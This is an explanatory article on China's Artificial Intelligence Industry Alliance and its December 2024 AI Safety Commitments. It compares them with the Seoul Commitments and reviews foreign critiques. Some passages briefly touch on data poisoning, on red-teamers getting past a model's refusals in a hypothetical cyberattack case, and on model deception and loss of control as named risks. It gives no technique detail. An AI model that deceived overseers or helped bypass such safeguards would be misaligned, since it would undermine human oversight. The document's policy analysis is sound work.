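# China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance and Its AI Safety Commitments

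## The alliance, its host and its safety work before December 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (中国人工智能产业发展联盟, AIIA) is a Chinese industry body founded in October 2017. Its members include technology companies, universities, research institutes and government bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) hosts its secretariat. CAICT is a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Most of the alliance's work consists of conferences, competitions, training courses and technical specifications. In 2019 it also began drafting codes of conduct for AI developers. In December 2024 it issued the one that drew attention abroad, a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies.

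### Founding and membership

In 2016, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called for the alliance's creation in a three-year AI plan. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, which sets national AI policy to 2030, then urged companies, universities and research institutes to form an alliance of this kind. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, write that four state bodies led the group of institutions that founded it: the planning commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. New America's *Translation* (2019), based on the alliance's website, names CAICT as the leading founder. Both accounts can be true if the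 ministries sponsored the project and their institutes carried it out, and Luong and Arnold do list CAICT among the founders.

New America's figures for June 2019 add up to a little over 400 alliance members. By February 2026, the alliance had 1,439 members and 45 working groups, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

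Luong and Arnold counted 567 members on the alliance's March 2020 membership list, including 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. This fits the alliance's formal description as "driven by the market and dominated by companies". The alliance ranks its members as vice-chairs, board members and ordinary members. State-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the 28 vice-chair seats, but only 19 percent of the 189 board seats and 9 percent of the ordinary memberships. The vice-chairs included China Mobile and the state aerospace group China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, alongside private firms such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

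The list predates the boom in large language models, and only about 2 percent of the AI-focused companies on it were building general-purpose tools, so the state's share of the top tier may have changed since. But the alliance's ties to its ministry are at least as visible in 2026 as they were in 2020.

### From the ministry to the companies

MIIT makes industrial policy for manufacturing, telecoms and software. In AI, it coordinates the deployment and testing of applications through a network of think tanks and industry alliances, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US government study. CAICT is one of these think tanks. Its experts contribute to policy and legislation and often publish articles explaining the ministry's thinking, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety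 institutes. CAICT has also tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018.

Three of the alliance's leaders also hold or have held posts at CAICT or MIIT. Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA. Both titles appear in the announcement of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revision of the 2024 commitments issued in the name of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions. Wei Kai heads the alliance's General Group and is also secretary-general of MIIT's committee on AI standards, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, chairs the Strategic Committee that the alliance created in 2025.

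In practice the ministry names a priority, CAICT turns it into a text or a test, and the alliance supplies the platform and the companies. The clearest examples are recent. At the alliance's meeting in February 2026, MIIT official Gan Xiaobin listed stronger self-regulation by industry among the ministry's priorities, and Yu named industry self-discipline as one of the alliance's five tasks for the year. A month later an MIIT platform published advice on the security risks of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (software that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer). The alliance issued its own warning the next day, according to the dates in AIIA (2026), a guide to deploying such agents. The 2024 Commitments came about in a similar way. CAICT says in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance, that it drafted them and published them through the alliance.

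The alliance's work may also shape government standards. It published 58 technical specifications in 2025. In April 2026 the vice-chair of a partner committee described a joint scheme with the alliance and MIIT's standards committee, under which mature drafts would feed into the ministry's own standards for the sector. A more official version of an alliance document may therefore later bind the companies that helped to write it.

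"Voluntary" means something different in the AIIA than in a Western trade association, which usually answers to its paying members and lobbies the government on their behalf. In the AIIA, the ministry's think tank writes the text, gathers the signatures and tests the signatories' products. A firm that stays out is declining something its industrial ministry wants. Taking part can also bring money. According to Luong and Arnold, the start-up iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI contest in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. In Hangzhou, companies must take part in a local alliance to qualify for certain city research subsidies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*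 (2025) that MIIT's backing gives the 2024 promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually keep close to government priorities.

That seems right, but a ministry's backing does not turn a promise into an order. Nothing in the alliance's structure gives it a regulator's power to fine a member, and developers must register public chatbots with the CAC, not MIIT. Luong and Arnold caution that even state-owned enterprises do not follow every instruction from above. They also found that the alliance's AI-focused companies were most active in business services such as consulting and marketing, which the government's action plan for the AI industry did not single out. Members evidently followed customer demand. The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping's Complicated Quest for the State-Corporate Technology Complex* (2021) similarly concludes that state-backed members nearly dominate the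 leadership, but that the tension between government aims and the market limits what the government can do with the alliance.

### The draft Joint Pledge of 2019

The alliance's safety documents can be ambiguous because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". It is the word for "safety" in "AI safety", and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that it is also the second half of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the international field of AI safety had taken its present shape, so a Chinese text on the subject may be about hackers, social order, or a system that its operators can no longer control, and often it is about several of these at once.

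The alliance's first code of conduct uses one Chinese word for both safety and security. The alliance released the code, a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline, on 31 May 2019 and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. Article 5, titled "secure/safe and controllable" in New America's translation, covers resistance to tampering, which an English speaker would call security, and the ability of humans to supervise a system and promptly take it over, which is a safety matter.

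The draft has 18 articles. The opening ones are general: AI should serve human dignity and well-being, treat people fairly and avoid harm. The next group is more concrete. Signatories would

- assess the safety and potential risks of their systems, and keep them controllable throughout their life (Article 5);
- make the logic and decisions of their algorithms explainable and traceable (Article 6);
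- limit the personal data they collect, with extra protection for minors (Article 7);
- settle who is responsible at each stage, so that someone answers promptly when harm occurs (Article 8);
- keep testing algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, age, religion and other traits (Article 9).

A third group concerns conduct. Companies would carry out ethical reviews, build up supervision within the industry, share open-source tools, retrain workers whose jobs AI has replaced, and continue to study the technology's risks. Article 11 looks the most important in hindsight. It commits signatories to helping write standards, making principles such as controllability and transparency more measurable, and building the capacity to assess them. CAICT later offered this kind of measurement with its safety tests.

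The draft contains no penalties, deadlines or reporting duties. Signatories would "accept society's supervision", and the alliance would keep the right to revise and interpret the text. New America called the alliance "pseudo-official" and thought the draft could become an important common starting point for Chinese AI developers. It also said it was unclear whether all members would sign a final version.

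Singer claims much more for this early work. He writes that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials offered recommendations and created the Joint Pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these recommendations "formed the foundation" for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If he is right, foreign readers should treat the 2024 Commitments as a preview of Chinese law, so his claim is worth checking.

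The draft pledge only partly supports this claim. Its clauses on explainable logic (Article 6), protection of minors' data (Article 7) and bias tests (Article 9) would fit in a regulation on recommendation algorithms, but the draft mentions neither recommendation systems nor synthetic media. It contains no duty to file algorithms with a regulator or to label AI-generated content, though labelling is the first thing one would look for in a precursor to a deepfake rule. CAICT's 2026 report describes China's present system as a chain of algorithm filing, security assessment and enforcement campaigns. The pledge has an equivalent only for the security assessment, which the companies would carry out themselves.

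The pledge and the later regulations could also share themes because both drew on existing official language. The State Council's 2017 plan had already called for attention to AI ethics, and New America observed that phrases like "secure/safe and controllable" and "self-discipline" matched broader trends in Chinese digital governance. Singer could still be right about the working groups' other recommendations, which may have been more specific than the pledge, but he does not trace any particular clause into either regulation. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the alliance was one of the places where officials and companies discussed these ideas before regulators wrote binding rules.

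### The Safety Governance Committee

As large models spread, several of the alliance's working groups began to touch on AI safety. In October 2023 the alliance announced a "Deep Alignment" project, meant to produce a practical guide and tools for aligning general-purpose AI with human values. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had found no output from the project by the time the paper was published. The policy and law group held a forum on the risks of artificial general intelligence and a seminar on a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars, which would require safety assessments for "critical AI". A group on science and technology ethics started work in January 2024.

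The Safety Governance Committee (安全治理委员会) is the body that matters most for the later commitments. A search for its founding papers turned up neither a date nor a member list, but it was active by March 2024. The closest thing to a member list is the list of organisations that drafted the committee's 2026 guide to agents. They were CAICT, which is the ministry's think tank, and seven technology companies: Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Several of these companies are among China's leading model developers. The committee may have other members that did not help draft the guide.

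Readers can easily mistake it for a committee of the Cyber Security Association of China that has almost the same name. English translations add to the confusion by rendering the same word, *anquan*, as "security" in one name and "safety" in the other. The association's committee on AI security governance (人工智能安全治理专业委员会) held its first meeting in Beijing. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* dates the meeting to 12 October 2023. The state newspaper Global Times listed the founders as the national computer emergency response centre, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. The first intake was 58 organisations.

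The two committees are tied to different government agencies. The CAC manages the Cyber Security Association, and a CAC deputy director, Zhao Zeliang, spoke at the launch of the association's committee. The AIIA's committee is tied to MIIT. The association's committee later published a state-promoted collection of Chinese text, while the alliance's committee has concentrated on tests and guidance for companies. Huawei has taken part in both committees, which suggests that a large developer needs to deal with both agencies.

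With CAICT, the alliance's committee produced the AI Safety Benchmark, a large bank of test questions for Chinese models. It also served as the channel for a project that bears more directly on the promises of December 2024. In March 2024 CAICT and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, called on organisations to submit examples of good practice in managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The topics included

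- model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully;
- security controls, including protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model;
- channels for reporting vulnerabilities;
- watermarks for AI-generated content;
- monitoring for misuse;
- "responsible extension plans".

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the last phrase is apparently a Chinese rendering of what Anthropic calls a Responsible Scaling Policy. In such a policy, a developer sets danger levels in advance and commits to specific steps if a model reaches them. The committee was thus asking Chinese companies about risk thresholds roughly nine months before the alliance published its own commitments.

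## The December 2024 commitments compared with the Seoul commitments

Seventeen companies endorsed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates its English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) to 1 December, which is probably a placeholder for the month. CAICT's July 2025 announcement, reposted by the security news site Secrss (2025), gives only "December 2024".

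The document has a short preamble and six commitments. In the preamble, the companies adopt the commitments as their code of conduct and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". They do not agree to any deadline, penalty or inspection. Outsiders can therefore check a promise only by reading what the company publishes and testing its products.

### The six commitments

Under Commitment I, each company agrees to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and write down how it will find and reduce them. It also agrees to set "realistic safety risk baselines". In the 2025 revision, at least, the Chinese phrase means baselines that fit "actual needs", so the company decides how demanding they are. The clause does not require companies to publish the leader's name or the baselines. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories for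 details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025.

In Commitment I, signatories also promise to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", but the commitment does not define "appropriate". Several signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release models whose weights anyone can download. A company can patch or switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. CAICT warned in a December 2024 report on risk governance that flaws in open models can spread quickly across borders, and that rules for such models would be easier for governments to write than to enforce. However, open models are easier for outsiders to examine, because a researcher can download one and test its safeguards.

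Under Commitment II, companies red-team their models before each release or update. According to CAICT's report, testers imitate real attackers, search the software for flaws and back doors, and feed the model inputs designed to trick it, while a "blue team" works on the defences. For large models, the companies prioritise testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment does not mention cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, although CAICT's report briefly warns that people could misuse AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

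Outsiders can test a model once it is public. In 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Such tests show how a model behaves, but an outsider would need a dated test report to know whether the developer tested it before release. CAICT can compare companies' models using the AI Safety Benchmark, which had more than 500,000 test inputs and over 80 prompt-attack templates at the end of 2024. CAICT says the inputs cover forbidden content, information leaks and social ethics, so a good score would reveal little about whether a model can help someone break into a network.

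Under Commitment III, companies promise to guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. They also promise to encrypt customers' usage data, restrict access to it, and prevent the model from disclosing business secrets or private information without authorisation. Researchers can check part of this by trying to make a model repeat personal data, but checking how a company stores its data would require an audit, which the commitment does not provide for.

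Commitment IV extends the same approach to infrastructure. Companies commit to monitor the hardware and software that run their AI systems, carry out regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and prepare an incident plan that assigns responsibility in advance. Outsiders can see little of this until something goes wrong, though anyone can find a badly configured server. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers, which by default opened a network port without checking who was connecting. An attacker could therefore reach a DeepSeek model installed this way and extract sensitive information or disable the service. DeepSeek did not make Ollama or run those servers, and the commitment does not say how far a developer's duty extends when other people deploy its model.

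The transparency promise in Commitment V is the easiest to check. Companies promise to disclose their safety measures and publish each model's capabilities, suitable fields of use and limitations. They also promise to warn the public of potential risks in model documentation, service agreements or similar texts. Outsiders can look for these documents and compare them with the model's behaviour, but it is much harder to tell whether a company found a risk and left it out.

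In Commitment VI, the companies promise to research frontier safety. They will study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied intelligence, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. This choice reflects CAICT's concerns at the time. Its December 2024 report says new products in both fields were appearing so fast that safety governance struggled to keep up. The 2025 revision dropped both terms. The companies also promise to share their findings, so an outsider can count publications, but the commitment sets no minimum and one modest paper would arguably satisfy it.

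### Who signed

The 17 companies, under the names most readers know, were

- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent;
- the language-model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and 4Paradigm;
- the state-owned telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom;
- the security company 360.

The official list is harder to read because it uses legal names. Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business, Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax, and Zero One Everything is 01.AI. The English version also mistranslates DeepSeek's Chinese name as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research". ByteDance and China Telecom signed through subsidiaries, and it is unclear from the text whether the commitments cover the rest of either group.

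Moonshot is the most important developer missing from the list. A month after the signing, Singer named Moonshot and DeepSeek as companies whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1. StepFun is also missing, although it later helped draft the alliance's 2026 guide to agents. CAICT counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so five more companies had joined by then, but the count does not show whether Moonshot or StepFun was among them. The list includes only companies, so state-backed research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory are absent too.

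### The Seoul text beside the Chinese one

The closest foreign equivalent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had signed, of which only Zhipu was Chinese. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its list. All three Chinese companies also signed the alliance's commitments, so 14 of the alliance's 17 original signatories have signed only the Chinese commitments.

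The table compares the 2024 Commitments with the text of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | 2024 Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with priorities for testing large ones | Frontier models only |
| Organisation | A safety leader and a specialised team | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources |
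| Limits on risk | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Internal and external red-teaming; risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, during training |
| Data | Protection against poisoning; encryption and access controls | No specific promise |
| Security | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident plans | Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders |
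| Open-source releases | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |
| Public information | Capabilities, fields of use, limitations and risks | Capabilities, limitations and appropriate or inappropriate uses; progress on the commitments |
| Outside scrutiny | General acceptance of oversight | An account of how outsiders take part, if at all; incentives for outsiders to report flaws |
| Research | Risks in frontier applications such as agents and embodied AI | Societal risks of frontier models |
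| Inadequate safeguards | No specific promise | In the extreme, no development or deployment |

The two texts overlap a good deal. A company that followed either one would have people in charge of safety, a red team and public documents about its models' limits. Singer is also right that the Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure. Those clauses address problems that a bank or a hospital would raise before buying an AI product, and they would be useful even if no model ever became capable of catastrophic harm.

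The 2024 Commitments also cover more models than the Seoul Commitments, because they apply to a company's AI models whether or not they are at the frontier. The Seoul Commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which they define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose best model trails the leaders could therefore argue that it has made no promise about that model yet.

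The Chinese text, however, covers frontier risks in much less detail than the Seoul Commitments. It leaves out several topics from the March 2024 call for good practice, including watermarks, "responsible extension plans" and the protection of model weights. The Seoul Commitments include protection for unreleased weights and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. Their central requirement, which is close to a responsible extension plan, was that each company publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

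Thresholds are the core of such a framework. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds as predefined points at which a model's potential risks call for closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. Under the Seoul text, companies explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable risk, and monitor how close a model is to crossing a threshold. It should also "be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies seek advice on thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, which in Zhipu's case means the Chinese government.

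A baseline is a looser idea than a Seoul threshold. In its January 2026 report, CAICT uses "safety baseline" for the security design and entry standards that a company sets when it plans a model, which are a minimum standard for a product. It uses a separate term, "risk criteria", for the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, and cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. A signatory could write a baseline that works like a Seoul threshold, with a measurable danger level and a required response, but Commitment I does not oblige it to.

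### A model that helps with cyberattacks

To see the practical difference, suppose a developer is about to release a large model, and its red team finds that the model can guide someone with little training through a serious cyberattack. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and adds filters, but the testers still get past both, and no other safeguard is good enough.

If the company had followed the Seoul Commitments, it would already have set a threshold for severe cyber risk, and its safety team would conclude from the test results that the model exceeded it. Clause III would have required a plan for bringing the risk back down, and in this case the plan has failed. Under Clause IV, the company may then deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and in the extreme it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". So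 the company would have to hold the model back.

A company that makes such a promise writes its own threshold and judges its own model, so a vague threshold or an undemanding test could let the release go ahead. But developers have adopted the idea, at least on paper. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that the company policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Where a company has published its threshold, outsiders can also test the model themselves and argue that it has crossed that threshold.

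Suppose the company had signed only the 2024 Commitments. Under Commitment I, its safety team would assess the danger, compare it with the company's baseline and follow the written process for reducing risks. The red-teaming would satisfy Commitment II. Under Commitment V, the company would warn the public of the risk, perhaps in the model's documentation. It could then release the model without violating the wording of any commitment, unless its own baseline ruled out the release.

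The commitments can be read more strictly, especially if the company plans an open-source release. It has promised "appropriate" safety measures for such releases, and if no measure is adequate, one could argue that the only appropriate choice is to keep the weights private. A conscientious safety leader might well argue this inside the company. An outsider would find it harder to argue, because the text contains no explicit duty to stop.

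The text that 17 companies signed in December 2024 does not commit them to halting development or deployment when the risk is too great. CAICT, which drafted it, knew of the idea, since its report from the same month describes how the Seoul signatories promised to set "risk thresholds" and to pause both when the risk was too great. The report's own advice to companies goes part of the way toward this. If a high-priority risk would have a large impact and a company cannot reduce it soon, the report recommends that the company give priority to avoiding the risk by delaying or cancelling deployment. It also recommends that companies decide whether a system is ready to deploy by comparing the risk that remains after safeguards with the level they consider acceptable, which is close to clause IV of the Seoul Commitments.

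Despite the omission, a dangerous model might not reach the Chinese public, because the CAC could refuse to register a chatbot built on it. But the state would make that decision under its own rules, and the company would not have broken its promise to the alliance by applying to register the chatbot.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI differ because they have also promised, under the Seoul Commitments, not to deploy such a model. The usefulness of that promise depends on the thresholds behind it, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments.

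## How the commitments were read abroad

Two of the most detailed foreign readings of the 2024 Commitments contradict each other. In January 2025, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took them as evidence that Chinese and Western developers were converging on AI safety. Six months later, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, called the convergence imagined. Singer relied mainly on the wording of the commitments, while Colville looked at the content rules the same companies must follow.

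### Singer's case for convergence

Singer's article appeared on 28 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released the open-source model that made the company famous abroad. He saw a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries that frontier AI needs safeguards. The two governments had agreed on little beyond keeping a human in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese and Seoul texts contained similar promises, sometimes in identical language, and Singer inferred that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

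Singer is probably right that the drafters drew on the Seoul commitments, since CAICT knew them well. But that familiarity also weakens his broader claim, because CAICT left out the thresholds and the promise to halt. The similar wording is good evidence that the drafters had read the Seoul text, but much weaker evidence that they had the same dangers in mind. Singer also writes that both texts promise red-teaming to identify "severe threats". The Chinese text does promise red-teaming, but its testing priorities are different.

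Singer suggests that the red lines may be missing for economic reasons. China wants AI to boost growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years, the government wants to show that it is not overregulating. He cites no Chinese official who gave this reason. His explanation fits the fact that CAICT advised companies to consider stopping a risky deployment but didn't ask them to promise it in public.

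Singer's argument about timing is easier to test. He writes that China often launches a domestic project, phrased in the Communist Party's language, before it joins a similar international effort. In his view, a policy idea has more lasting legitimacy in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. For example, China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023. If the pattern held, the commitments would prepare more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul Commitments around the Paris summit of February 2025.

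MiniMax and 01.AI did join, but the large technology groups did not, so the prediction came true only in part.

### Concordia AI's first assessment

In April 2025, Concordia AI called the commitments "the strongest collective position yet on AI safety by Chinese industry", but noted that they had no binding enforcement measures. The standard for comparison was fairly low, since the alliance's earlier attempt, the Joint Pledge of 2019, was only a draft.

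Concordia AI's better evidence of serious intent is what CAICT did after the signing. CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety teams and test datasets, encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies are built around thresholds, which the commitments themselves don't require. CAICT also planned to compile the best practices as guidance for the industry.

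That seems a fair reading of CAICT, but it offers little evidence about the companies, which could answer the request without adopting a threshold. Concordia AI is also close to the project, having worked with CAICT on the March 2024 call for good practice in managing frontier risks. This probably makes it well informed about CAICT's plans and perhaps more inclined to think well of them.

### Colville's critique

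Colville's article for the China Media Project came out on 30 July 2025, four days after China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He was replying to Singer and others such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville supported dialogue on catastrophic risks but objected that Chinese companies probably understand *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, as a Party-led project that puts political security first.

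Colville's main evidence is a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which he says the CAC released in March 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead lists the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration as the issuers. It gives 25 April as the date of issue and 1 November as the date the standard took effect. These corrections don't weaken Colville's argument. The standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024, so the signatories had ample time to anticipate it.

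The standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, but also promoting terrorism, violence or pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
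- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information.

To assess a service, the developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each other risk. The "core values" group therefore has at least 400 questions, a fifth of the minimum total. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system and history.

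Much depends on how testers interpret these categories. Colville cites a set of sample questions that was sold as a supplement to the standard and written partly by a body that played a key role in drafting it. In that set, advocating human rights can be a threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity", and academic research or public artwork could be a form of terrorism and extremism.

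Colville then links the commitments to the standard by counting 10 of the 17 signatories among the companies that had input into it. The official list of 41 drafting organisations supports his count. It includes Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, 360 and China Mobile, in some cases through a subsidiary. China Telecom is arguably an eleventh, because its network security company helped draft the standard and its AI company signed the commitments.

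The CAC's registration system gives the standard its force. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard as a recommended one on how to meet the government's binding rules of 2023. Under those rules, providers of generative AI that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. Colville states that any model legally launched in China must go through this process, which is a little too broad but holds for the public chatbots he tested.

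He asked three models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek's R1-0528. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave no programmes, only stock statements that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some, but it also promoted government-sponsored initiatives and the need for "national unity and social harmony". In response to another question, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had democratised at all.

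### How much the critique shows

Colville is right about political control, and later evidence strengthens his case. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a growing number of tests in which leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeat official positions. It also cites European assessments that found distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that political requirements have become more common in China's technical standards for generative AI.

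It is harder to draw a conclusion about the commitments from the standard. CAICT drafted the commitments but is not among the 41 organisations that drafted the standard. The commitments don't mention core socialist values, and much of the text is about ordinary security work such as encryption and penetration testing. One phrase in Commitment III, a promise to prevent "unauthorized outputs", could cover censorship, but in context it seems to be about leaks of private data and business secrets.

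The chatbot test is also weak evidence about the companies' promises. Colville reports one question put to three models and one further answer from Zhipu's. These illustrate a pattern that other researchers have documented more fully, but they don't show whether Zhipu has a safety team or whether DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous cyber skills. Zhipu's model gave the most overtly political answer Colville quotes, even though Zhipu isn't on the list of drafters. Registration with the CAC, which applies to all three companies' public services, probably explains the answers better than any company's part in writing the standard.

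The same institution can also work on both political control and catastrophic risk. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is responsible for the content standard and helped publish a governance framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American non-profit concerned with extreme AI risks, quotes a later TC260 warning about AI's "recursive self-improvement" and says the committee also identified deception by models as a risk. Some individuals seem to do both kinds of work. Geng Hong of Fudan University, one of Zhang's co-authors, appears to be the Hong Geng named among the standard's main drafters. Colville himself notes that two scientists involved in the standard had written a paper with Singer on international AI safety.

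CAICT has also tested for more than political content. Zhang and colleagues report that it evaluated 15 code-generating models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often a non-specialist could get a model to produce complete attack code, which is close to the cyber misuse that Western frontier policies cover. However, most of the published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which translates CAICT's report. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* points out that CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in the same report.

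Colville's critique exposes a weakness in Commitment II. The companies promise to red-team their models, but the text doesn't say which dangers they must look for. None of the standard's 31 risks explicitly concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A company could therefore run the content tests it needs for the CAC, count them as red-teaming, and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. The term "red-teaming" appears in both the Chinese and the Seoul texts, but it may refer to tests for different dangers.

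Even the content rules may be weaker in practice than on paper. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) noted that companies were rushing to develop new models and that it was unclear how far they would follow the guidelines.

### Later assessments

Singer had become more cautious even before Colville replied to him. In June 2025, he and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the motivation within China to address catastrophic risks, "as elsewhere, might be limited", because the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth. That October, Singer and two colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers that the commitments still closely mirrored the Seoul commitments, but that the key indicator would be whether companies complied. They considered DeepSeek's absence from the 2025 Framework a bad sign, a reading that others dispute. They also cautioned that China's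 recent progress did not amount to "a high absolute level of concern or action".

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, view the commitments more favorably. They treat them as relevant to preparing for AI emergencies and quote promises to perform "alignment checks" throughout a model's life. That phrase isn't in the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's commitments, so their description may make the promises sound more demanding than they are. Their overall view of China's regulation is closer to Colville's, since they find that it mainly targets content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require frontier developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain policies with thresholds and planned responses.

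*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the most prominent international document to mention the commitments, does not evaluate them. It mentions them in one sentence, which states that 17 Chinese companies made pledges in December 2024 and that an update followed in 2025. The report lists them with the Seoul Commitments under "voluntary transparency commitments", although only one of the six Chinese promises concerns transparency. Singer and Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng both belonged to the report's writing group, so the brevity is unlikely to reflect ignorance of the subject. The report aims to synthesise evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

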